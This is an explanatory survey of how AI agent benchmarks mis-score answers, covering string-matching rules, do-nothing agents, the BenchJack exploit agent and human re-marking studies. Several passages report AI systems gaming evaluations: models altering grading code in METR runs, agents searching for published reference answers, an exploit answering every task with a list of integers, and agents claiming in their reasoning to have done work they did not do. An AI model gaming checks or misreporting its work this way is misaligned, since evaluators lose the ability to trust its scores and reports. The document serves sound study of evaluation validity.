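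The reference "N/A" causes a different problem when a check combines substring matching with the SQuAD normalization, which lowercases the letters and deletes the slash. The result, "na", occurs inside "final", so an agent that writes "The final answer is 12" would pass a task that has no answer.

Exact match avoids this accident but still rewards guessing. If a benchmark uses the same "N/A" reference for all its impossible tasks, an agent that always answers "N/A" gets all of them right. To maximize its score, an agent should answer "N/A" whenever it thinks the task is more likely to be impossible than its best guess is to be right. *WebArena Verified* instead uses separate status codes for different failures, such as a missing item or a denied permission, so the agent also has to identify why it could not do the task.

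### Right answers in the wrong form

Strict rules can instead reject correct answers. Each answer in the table below is correct but differs in form from the reference. The substring column is for a check that ignores capitalization but does no other normalization.

| Reference | Answer | SQuAD exact match | Substring | GAIA scorer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 5 kilometres | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.50 |
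| 3 May 2022 | May 3, 2022 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1.00 |
| 3 May 2022 | 2022-05-03 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.00 |
| 5876 | 5,876 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1.00 |
| 90 | 90 people | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.67 |
| zero | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.00 |
| 4.41 (a percentage) | 0.0441 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.00 |

Token F1 gives full credit to a date with its words reordered but none to the same date written in numerals. Only the substring check passes "90 people", but it fails an answer that differs from the reference only by a thousands separator.

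People make these formatting choices too. *Quasar* (2017), an early question-answering benchmark, reports that its human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the reference was "zero". *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) mentions the same problem with "6" and "six". In one configuration in that paper, an LLM judge marked 90.0% of answers correct, while a substring check passed 78.1%. Some of that gap may come from the judge being too lenient.

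Partial lists are harder to classify. Suppose a task asks for three cities and the agent finds two. Exact match, GAIA's scorer and a substring check that requires all three names give the answer zero, the same score as finding none. Token F1 gives it 0.80 if the names are single words, and gives slightly less, 0.75, to an answer with all three cities and two wrong ones. Neither zero nor 0.80 is clearly the wrong score for the incomplete list, because that depends on whether the person asking could use it.

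A format mismatch can affect many answers at once. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, audited a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines and a script compares the resulting tables with reference tables. One column was for the growth rate of each country's gross national product. The agent gave the rate as a fraction, 0.0441 for Aruba, while the reference gave it as a percentage, 4.41. All 178 values in the column differed from the reference by a factor of exactly 100, so the script matched none of them.

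Zanoli and colleagues call this an "evaluation false positive" because the script wrongly reported an error, but the usual term for answer checks is a false negative. The benchmark passes a table only if all its columns match, so the difference in scale alone failed the whole table. Accepting either scale would fix this, but it would also pass an agent whose answer was actually wrong by a factor of 100.

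GAIA's scorer would not have helped, because it deletes percent signs without rescaling the number. "4.41%" therefore matches 4.41, but the equivalent "0.0441" does not. The SQuAD script deletes decimal points, so it would also reject "0.0441" and would accept the wrong answers "44.1" and "441".

### Does a stated format settle the matter?

A benchmark builder can reply that agents should follow the format they are given, so a format failure is the agent's fault. This is convincing if the task states the format and the user needs it. For example, if the agent's output goes straight into a spreadsheet column of percentages, entering 0.0441 is a mistake because the spreadsheet's users will read the growth rate as 0.0441%.

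The reply is weaker if the required format only makes marking easier. An agent that finds the right clinical trial but answers "90 people" when told to give only a number has failed to follow an instruction, but it has done the browsing. Marking it wrong makes sense if the score is meant to include instruction-following, but misleads readers who take the score as a measure of how well the agent finds information.

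A reply that misses the expected format fails even if that format is only implicit. The growth-rate column was described only as "The GNP growth rate of the country", and Zanoli and colleagues argue that "rate" normally means a fraction, which would make the agent's version more faithful. Zhu and colleagues count breaches of a stated format as true failures, but they also ask builders to state any format that the scoring program assumes. They cite an earlier finding that such unstated assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. A reply that follows the instructions also fails if they contradict the scorer, as when GAIA's instructions call for commas in a number whose reference has none.

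An instruction that states the answer format can still leave choices open. In ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, one task requires the monthly count of successful orders from May to December 2022, as a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field. The structure is fixed, but an agent could still write the first month as "May", "05" or "2022-05". Either the check has to treat these as the same month, or the instruction has to specify which form to use.

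The answers to some requests have no natural fixed format, and making them checkable changes the task. One WebArena request was for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. ServiceNow replaced it with a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer exactly, but the agent no longer has to decide which criticisms are the main ones.

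How much these weaknesses distort a score depends on what agents write. If every agent submits one name, a substring check produces no false positives from listing, even if it would accept a list of forty names. An exact-match check that rejects "5 kilometres" doesn't lower any scores if every agent writes "5 km".

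## Tests with agents that do no work

One way to test whether a check accepts wrong answers is to run it on the output of a trivial agent, which returns nothing, gives the same text for every task or outputs all the data it can reach. Such an agent can't have solved a task, so every pass it gets can be counted as a false positive without anyone reading its runs.

The score of an agent that does no work equals the false-positive rate *a*, so it is easy to interpret, but it covers only answers like the ones the agent gave. Submitting an empty answer exposes tasks that require no text, and submitting a long list of numbers exposes substring checks with short reference answers. Neither test would show that an LLM judge accepts the wrong customer's name.

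Trivial agents can't reveal false negatives, because they give no right answers for the check to reject. Dong and colleagues attributed five of the 23 failed WebArena runs they audited to false negatives. The natural complement is an agent that always succeeds, which Zhu and colleagues call an oracle solver and ask benchmark builders to supply. But a solver that submits the stored reference answer passes exact match automatically. To find false negatives, it would have to word its right answers in all the ways real agents do.

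### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected 17 benchmarks, most of which major AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025. They studied known problems with such benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items according to ddkang's blog post about the work, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. They applied the checklist to ten of the 17. Four of these ten compare answer text: GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The other six (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, MLE-bench and OSWorld) mostly run tests on code or inspect the state of a computer. When the checklist revealed a new problem, the team tried to measure its effect, in some cases with a trivial agent.

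The checklist has two main requirements. Task validity means an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the check's result matches whether the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, and seven fell short on outcome validity. The checklist also covers what benchmark builders should report, and all ten fell short on that.

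Five of the outcome items concern string matching:

| Checklist item | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for equivalent wording | Met | Met |
| Allows for redundant words | Met | Met |
| Handles negation, such as "not" | Not met | Not met |
| Resists an agent that lists all possible answers | Not met | Not met |
| Has references too complex to guess | Not met | Not met |

The first two items guard against false negatives and the other three against false positives. The verdicts are judgments about a benchmark's design and can be generous. WebArena gets credit for handling equivalent wording because it expects answers in a standard format, yet the same paper's case study criticizes its exact match for rejecting alternative expressions.

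The totals also depend on which items apply. On their project website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues give GAIA 100 out of 100 for outcome validity, and τ-bench and WebArena 50 each. They applied only two outcome items to GAIA, on whether the task states its answer format and whether an agent could pass by guessing. Neither item covers equivalent wording, so GAIA can get full marks even though its scorer rejects some correct answers, such as "White; 5,876".

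Under one of the reporting items, builders should publish the score of a trivial agent. Only GAIA got the point, for including a search engine's results. The other nine benchmarks report no such score, though their builders could easily have run a do-nothing agent before release.

### Doing nothing on τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues ran two trivial agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One returned immediately without doing anything. The other, which they call a spamming agent, output all the data. The task counts below are based on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

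| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | 38% (19 tasks) | 6.0% (about 7 tasks) |
| Outputs all the data | 40% (20 tasks) | 9.6% (11 tasks) |
| Gain from outputting the data | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The agent does the same thing on each attempt, so the rates don't depend on the number of attempts or on whether it must succeed every time or at least once.

In a typical case, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task lists no text that the agent's messages must contain. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it gets full credit without showing any knowledge of the airline's rules.

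Most of the spamming agent's score comes from tasks like this one. An agent can pass 19 of the 20 airline tasks it passed, and about 7 of the 11 retail tasks, without saying anything. Substring matching explains only the remaining passes, where the required text appears word for word in the database. The 40% is therefore poor evidence that substring checks are easy to fool. A stricter matching rule would remove only one airline pass, because the other 19 tasks have no required text to match. To fix those tasks, the builders would have to test whether the agent told the customer that it was refusing, and a refusal can take many forms.

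A second team has found the same weakness on the retail set. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a probe that replayed τ-bench's published runs through its reward function, without calling a model. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, about two fewer than Zhu and colleagues' 6.0% implies. Different versions of the data or the code could explain the gap. The researchers also altered a run that had passed. Corrupting one of its database changes lowered the score from 1 to 0, and so did a wrong required string. The scorer can therefore reject a wrong answer when the task includes something to compare it with.

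### Reading a score against the 38%

Zhu and colleagues point out that the do-nothing agent beats a GPT-4o agent that solved 35% of the airline tasks. In the slides *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu makes the same comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which also scored 35%. GPT-5 at medium effort and o3 scored lower in the airline results of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, at 30% and 20%, while the best entry, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 54%.

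The do-nothing agent's 38% error rate doesn't apply to an agent that acts. An agent that tries to help can fail the silent tasks, for example by cancelling a ticket it should have left alone. Correcting o3's score with *a* = 38% and no false negatives gives a true success rate of (20 − 38)/(100 − 38), or −29%, which is impossible.

The 38% does, however, limit how much of a score can come from silent tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks. At most 19 of those can be silent, so it passed at least 8 of the 31 tasks that require a change or some text. An agent that scored 30%, or 15 tasks, may have passed none of those 31. Separate scores for the 19 silent tasks and the other 31 would be more informative than either the total or a corrected total, although the check still could not distinguish a proper refusal on a silent task from no reply.

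These results apply to τ-bench as first released. The code repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* offers a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Scores on that version therefore need their own do-nothing baseline.

### Four figures for WebArena

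The evidence on WebArena is harder to read, because the figures from Zhu and colleagues differ in size and in what they blame.

| Where it appears | Figure | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, introduction | Overestimate of 5.2% | Various problems with string matching |
| Paper, findings | Overestimate of 1.4–5.2% | Listing of possible answers, and an LLM judge without validation |
| Paper, appendix | A do-nothing agent passes 4.4% | None stated with the figure |
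| Blog post by ddkang | Misestimate of 1.6–5.2% | Strict string matching and a naive LLM judge |

Of the causes in the table, strict string matching lowers a score, while listing and a lenient judge raise it, so "misestimate" is more accurate than "overestimate". The range also combines the effects of string rules and a language model, so it can't be used as the false-positive rate of WebArena's substring check.

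Zhou and colleagues did test the judge, though hardly on near misses, and the checklist's own appendix credits WebArena for the tests, so it is too strong to say that nobody validated it. In the paper's worked example, a near miss, the judge accepted 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63. A substring check would have rejected the agent's answer because it doesn't contain "63", although the example is sometimes used to illustrate bad string matching. The answer came from an agent that had searched for the route and got it wrong, not from a trivial agent.

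Only the 4.4% comes from an agent that did no work. It amounts to about 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks, probably the impossible ones, on which the judge accepts an empty reply. GPT-4's success rates on the impossible tasks are also consistent with a total of 36, since 77.78% (with a hint) is 28 out of 36 and 44.44% (without) is 16 out of 36. If this is right, the do-nothing agent beats GPT-4 on these tasks even when GPT-4 has the hint. The do-nothing agent's score would then be little evidence about tasks that have an answer to find.

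### A fixed answer for every task

An empty answer is a weak test of substring matching because it contains no text for the reference to match. Wang and colleagues built a more demanding test, BenchJack, in which a coding agent searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing the tasks. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for eight classes of flaw, and then writes a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a run.

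BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. Its near-perfect score on WebArena relied on reference answers that the agent could access during the run, so that score doesn't measure how weak the string matching is.

A better measure is the team's fixed answer of integers and yes/no words, which still passed 52 of WebArena's 812 tasks (6.4%) after a first round of repairs to the benchmark. It works on yes/no questions and on "how many" questions with a reference answer such as "0", "2" or "6". WebArena scores 335 tasks by string matching alone. If all 52 passes are among these, the fixed answer passes about 16% of them.

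The repairs had included a 4 KB limit on answer length. The integers from 0 to 999, separated by spaces, take up 3,889 characters, so the list just fits. A much tighter limit would still allow lists of small numbers. The integers from 0 to 36 take up 100 characters, about the length of an ordinary sentence, and include all three example references.

Even so, weak string matching was among the less severe classes of flaw that BenchJack found. Wang and colleagues explain that such flaws may not be exploitable at all, or only on certain kinds of task. Flaws that let the agent interfere with the scoring program were far more damaging, since a single one could let an agent pass every task in a benchmark. The paper does list string matching among the major flaws on WebArena, where many reference answers are short, but 6.4% is far below the near-perfect score that exposed answers made possible.

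### What the patching rounds measured

Wang and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks can be repaired. A second coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit, and BenchJack then attacked the patched version. They define the hack rate as the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass without solving them.

One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the hack rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On the others, the patches left basic design problems in place, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same environment, and BenchJack found new exploits.

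The team gave the four better-designed benchmarks, including WebArena, up to three rounds, and all four ended below 10%. WebArena fell from nearly 100% to 6.4% after the first round, when only the fixed answer still worked, and reached 0% within three rounds. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, also reached 0%.

A hack rate of 0% means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but others may still exist. The hack rate also measures only false positives, so a check that rejected every answer would score 0% too. Wang and colleagues advise requiring exact or nearly exact matches for short references, which would make the check reject the list of integers. Applied strictly, this rule would also reject the correct answer "There are 0 reviews" when the reference is "0". Determining whether a patch has improved the check overall therefore requires running it on correct answers as well.

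### Near-perfect scores on GAIA

The same Berkeley group published a blog post in April 2026 on an audit of eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the group's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored at or near 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

Buntz doesn't explain how the GAIA exploit worked, but the scoring code that Hugging Face hosts helps narrow down the possibilities. GAIA's normalization makes some different answers match, such as "version 1.5" and "version 15". An agent can benefit from such a collision only by submitting the reference's letters and digits in the right order, so it must already be very close to the answer. A single fixed answer can pass only the questions whose references it equals after normalization, and a long list of guesses fails. Collisions therefore can't get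 an agent with no knowledge of the answers close to a 98% score. The agent in the GAIA exploit must have had the answers or exploited something other than the string comparison.

Many of GAIA's answers are easy to get. According to its leaderboard page, the development set is fully public and only the test answers are private. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public set, which they say is no longer informative. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page reports results for agents on that public set.

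Changing the matching rule can't stop an agent from copying a public answer, because the copied string is correct. Copying can even help the agent avoid some false negatives, such as the one caused by the comma in "5,876". A benchmark may need both private answers to prevent copying and better normalization to reduce collisions, but if the agent got its 98% by copying, that score is evidence only for keeping the answers private.

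### Do ordinary agents pass this way?

A trivial agent's score shows how many tasks an agent could pass without doing them, but not how often agents that are trying to do the tasks pass for the same reasons. In their work on BenchJack, Wang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and they think some would be hard for a model to construct.

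The fixed list of integers isn't hard to write, but an agent has little reason to write one unless it knows or suspects how the check works. The evidence that Wang and colleagues cite for spontaneous cheating comes mostly from other settings. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs, by methods such as altering the grading code. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function. A web agent that only reads a request and submits an answer normally sees neither the matching rule nor the code that applies it.

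Agents sometimes look for the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to inspect its logs and found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Public reference answers are therefore a practical concern in ordinary runs, whatever the matching rule.

An agent can also get an unearned pass by accident. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a WildClawBench run in which an agent was asked to summarize a book chapter. The agent read the file and stopped, leaving an empty submission, and the benchmark gave it full credit. The paper classes this as an evaluator failure and reports no attempt by the agent to exploit it. The benchmark didn't use a string check here, but an agent on τ-bench can pass in the same way if it crashes or gives up before replying to a customer whose request it should refuse.

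How often this happens depends on the agent. An agent that crashes often would get more of τ-bench's silent passes, and one that writes long answers would match more of WebArena's short references by chance. Measuring the rate requires reading the answers of ordinary agents that passed. The tasks that a trivial agent passes are a sensible place to start.

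## Recorded runs marked again by people

Researchers can also have people judge answers that a check has already scored and count how often they disagree with the check. This shows which errors the check makes on answers from real systems. But people disagree with each other, and their time is expensive, so many studies re-mark only the answers that failed. These studies assume that every pass was right, so the corrected score can't be lower than the original.

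### Right answers that exact match rejected

For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), Bulian, Buck and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments on answers to SQuAD questions. Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, a reference answer and a system's answer that didn't match it. They accepted the system's answer if it conveyed at least as much information as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. They accepted 55% of the answers.

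Some of the accepted differences are small, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon's" or "0.5–1.4 m" for "50–140 cm". Others depend on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked which types of teachers were retiring, so a rule that compares only the two strings can't reliably get such cases right.

Exact match was much less accurate on longer answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) ran 12 systems on 301 questions from an open-domain version of Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers, using a search engine where necessary and without knowing which answers were references. A third person settled the 202 on which they disagreed. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, scored 12.6% under exact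 match and 71.4% according to the judges. When the prompt included 64 sample questions with answers, the exact-match score rose to 33.9% but the human score rose only to 75.8%, because the examples had mostly changed how the model worded its answers.

The judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half had the same meaning as the reference answer, and another 21% answered questions with several acceptable answers. Another 15% were either more or less specific than the reference, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and wrong references, which a looser matching rule can't fix. For example, the stored answer to a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche" instead of "Mestizos".

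The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in an earlier competition, described in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021). Three annotators rated each answer from eight systems. The paper reports that 13% of the answers that failed exact match were "definitely correct", but its scores imply between 8% and 29%, depending on the system. Human marking also reversed the order of the top two systems, which exact match had placed 0.1 points apart.

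### A current search agent

In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran a GPT-5.4 agent with three search services on 100 questions from SEALQA-HARD, a set of difficult search questions. Of the 300 answers, 65 matched the reference exactly. One author reviewed the other 235 without knowing which service the agent had used, and accepted 11 (4.7%).

This is far below the 67% of rejected answers that people accepted for InstructGPT, but that share depends heavily on how often the system is right. The table therefore also gives *b*, the share of right answers that the check rejected. All the calculations assume that exact matches were correct.

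| Study | System | Exact match | People | Rejected answers that people accepted | Right answers rejected (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* | FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 29% | 20% |
| Bulian and colleagues | BiDAF | 71.6% | 83.3% | 41% | 14% |
| Bulian and colleagues | Luke | 89.8% | 96.8% | 68% | 7% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 24% | 22% |
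| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 67% | 82% |
| Selvam and Ghosh | GPT-5.4 search agent | 21.7% | 25.3% | 5% | 14% |

People accepted about two thirds of the answers that exact match rejected from both Luke and InstructGPT, but exact match rejected only 7% of Luke's right answers, compared with 82% of InstructGPT's. The GPT-5.4 agent has a *b* of 14%, the same as BiDAF, a much older system that copied its answers from the passage.

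The GPT-5.4 agent had to put its answers after a fixed prefix, which probably kept the answers short. The 14% is a rough estimate because one reviewer made all the judgments and the 300 answers cover only 100 questions.

Requiring a set answer format creates a different problem, because the program must find the answer before it can compare it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) had two LLM judges relabel 1,770 outcomes from a strict string scorer. The judges agreed with the scorer on 96.6% and 95.9% of them. In most of the disagreements, the scorer couldn't read the answer, for instance because the agent had put the answer line in bold. On the 1,515 outcomes it could read, each judge agreed with it 98.2% of the time. Because both methods are automatic, these figures don't establish how often either was right.

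### Wrong references and wrong passes

People who re-mark answers also find errors in the reference answers. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four question-answering datasets and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong. They then marked eight open models' answers to the other 161 questions, 1,288 answers in all. The correlation with these human marks (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation) was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. Because the researchers had already removed the wrong references, these correlations measure only the quality of the comparison, whereas a benchmark's score is affected by both kinds of error.

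Exact match seldom produces false positives. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string matching often fails answers that people accept but rarely passes ones they reject. Substring checks are more prone to false positives. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether an agent's memory returns the latest version of a fact. Its manual review found that an agent passed with the outdated answer "rugby union" because it contains the reference answer, "rugby". The review also found a false negative, "goalie" for "goaltender".

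A review that looks only at failures tends to raise scores. *NumTrace* (2026), a test of financial analyst agents, examined a sample of Claude's failing claims and found 18 kinds of scorer fault. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate on one measure from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to the model's outputs. The researchers then froze the scorer and drew 60 passing and 60 failing claims from each agent for experts to review, which can reveal wrong passes as well as wrong failures.

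### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison on web agents, also covers both directions. It includes 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, WorkArena, AssistantBench, VisualWebArena (whose tasks depend on images) and WorkArena++ (a harder version of WorkArena). The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, but Llama was not run on VisualWebArena because it can't process images.

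Six researchers who work on web agents marked the runs. They saw each screenshot, each action and the agent's written reasoning, and decided whether the agent had achieved the goal. They also recorded side effects and repeated actions. For the GPT-4o runs on WebArena, a second annotator marked success independently and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Some of the check's apparent errors are therefore cases on which experts might disagree.

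On the 1,106 runs in the test set, the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. This means that 16.2% of their PASS verdicts were wrong and that they rejected 44.1% of true successes (*b*). The paper reports only percentages, but they determine the counts in this table.

| Benchmark | Runs | Successes according to experts | Passed by the rules | False positives | False negatives | FAIL verdicts that were wrong | True successes rejected (*b*) |
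|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6.7% | 87.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 54 | 8 | 33 | 14.9% | 41.8% |
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 81 | 17 | 55 | 24.0% | 46.2% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 34 | 0 | 3 | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 9.9% | 61.5% |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 197 | 32 | 130 | 14.3% | 44.1% |

The agents' combined success rate was 17.8% under the rules and 26.7% according to the experts. False negatives outnumbered false positives by four to one, but the rules still wrongly passed 17 WebArena runs (8.9% of those the experts judged unsuccessful). The do-nothing agent's 4.4% pass rate on the full benchmark is lower, as expected, because it can get unearned passes in only one way.

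Lù and colleagues don't separate errors in matching the answer from errors in checking the website's state, but they give one example of a matching error. A WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park fails, because the rule requires an exact match to "Acadia National Park".

AssistantBench is the only one of the five that relies on answer matching alone. Its rules rejected seven of the eight successful runs, and three of the four runs they passed had failed. These results are poor, but the counts are very small. AssistantBench also gives partial credit, and its scores across all runs total only about 3.2 points, so at least one of the four passes must have been a partial score. The number of passes therefore depends as much on the cut-off for partial scores as on the matching. WorkArena++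 relies on the state of the software and also has a high *b*, so rejecting successful runs isn't unique to string matching.

The WebArena figures can't be applied directly to the whole benchmark either, because Lù and colleagues sampled up to eight tasks for each combination of website and type of check. This gives rare types of check more weight than they have among the 812 tasks.

The errors also changed the order of agents. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6% under the rules, but the experts put GPT-4o ahead, 42.3% to 33.3%. The rules understated GPT-4o's score by 16.7 points and Qwen's by only 3.8. Each agent had 78 runs, so Qwen led by only three runs under the rules, and GPT-4o led by only seven under the experts' marking. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but adding the same correction to every agent's score would clearly be wrong.

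### LLM judges on the same runs

Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges on these runs. Each judge received the goal and the agent's actions and reasoning, and most also received the final page as a screenshot or text outline. The judges had higher recall than the rules (71.5% to 89.8%, compared with 55.9%) but lower precision (52.5% to 69.8%, compared with 83.8%). GPT-4o with the text outline had the highest precision of the judges.

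| Method | False positives | False negatives | Wrong runs passed (*a*) | True successes rejected (*b*) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 32 | 130 | 3.9% | 44.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o judge | 106 | 50 | 13.1% | 16.9% | 31.7% |
| Experts | – | – | – | – | 26.7% |

The rules made 162 errors and the judge made 156, so their overall accuracy was similar. Most of the rules' errors were successful runs marked as failures, while most of the judge's were failed runs marked as successes. The better choice depends on the use. For example, someone selecting successful runs as training examples would get more of them from the judge, but 30% of the runs it selected would be failures, compared with 16% for the rules.

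The judges' mistakes fall into four kinds, according to Lù and colleagues:

- The agent misread the page and the judge accepted its description. One agent opened the second item in the first row of products and wrote that it was in the second row.
- The agent claimed success in its reasoning. In one run it reported applying a search filter that it had never managed to apply.
- The judge missed part of the request. A user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the cart.
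- The judge overlooked a misused action. One agent found the travel time that the user wanted but then reported the task as impossible.

The first two errors arise because the judge reads the agent's account of its own work. A string check uses only the final answer, so that account can't affect its result.

GPT-4o is now an old judge, and newer models do better on some simpler marking tasks. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), an LLM judge marked 92.67% of 300 GPT-5.2 answers correctly, as checked by at least two people per answer. But those questions were about an agent's memory, and the judge had a reference answer. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents look up figures in scanned financial records, a judge passed 32 wrong answers even with the answer key, most off by one digit. The benchmark instead checks whether each figure falls within a narrow range.

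### An audit of failed runs

Dong and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, to review 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Each model received the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and labelled each run a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear. It also named the cause of each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs for which the models had given different verdicts or causes, plus 30 for which they had agreed. The final labels for the other 46 runs came only from the two models.

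The audit found that 15.3% of the FAIL verdicts were wrong. Sixteen runs (10.7%) were false negatives, and seven (4.7%) had broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts, 21.7%, for different reasons. Dong and colleagues attribute all five WebArena errors to string matching. In one, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five posts, but the check marked its answer wrong. The five wrong verdicts on AssistantBench came from broken tasks, which a better matching rule wouldn't have fixed. For example, one search engine returned an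 error and the next required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The eight OSWorld false negatives came from checks on the state of a desktop computer, so matching answer strings accounts for at least five of the 16 false negatives but probably not most of them.

Five out of 23 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, is

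(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 5/23 and *n* = 23, it runs from 9.7% to 41.9%. The data are therefore compatible with one wrong FAIL verdict in ten or with two in five.

That range covers only sampling error, and the labels are uncertain too. The two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of the runs they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Here, chance would have produced about 65% agreement because most runs were plainly failures. One group judged 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. GPT-5.5 also judged 13.5% wrong, and Claude 7.7%. The set deliberately included every run on which the models had disagreed, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary runs.

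The models agreed with people less than the two human groups agreed with each other. Agreement between a model and a human group ranged from 76.0% to 81.7%, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.32. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of 10. These results are the closest available measurement of current LLM judges on web runs. But the sample includes desktop runs, concentrates on hard cases and covers only failures, so the results can't replace the precision and recall figures for the older judges.

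### How far the two studies support each other

Dong and colleagues drew all 93 web runs in their audit from those that Lù and colleagues had released, so their WebArena results are not an independent replication. The audit found 21.7% of WebArena FAIL verdicts wrong, and the AgentRewardBench experts found 24.0% wrong. The match is evidence that a second set of markers reads those runs in much the same way, but it is little evidence about newer agents, which may word their answers differently. At the AgentRewardBench rates, the 93 web runs would include about 13 false negatives, and the audit found eight. Chance or stricter marking could account for the gap.

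The audit's 10.7% is much lower than AgentRewardBench's 44.1% mostly because the two figures have different denominators. The 10.7% is a share of FAIL verdicts, for which the AgentRewardBench figure is 14.3%, while the 44.1% is the share of true successes that the rules rejected. The audit's WebArena figure, 21.7% of FAIL verdicts, can be converted to *b*, the share of true successes rejected, using AgentRewardBench's counts of 229 failed runs and 64 correct passes. If 21.7% of those failures were really successes, the check rejected about 50 of 114 true successes, or 44%. The ends of the interval, 9.7% and 41.9%, give a *b* of roughly 26% and 60%.

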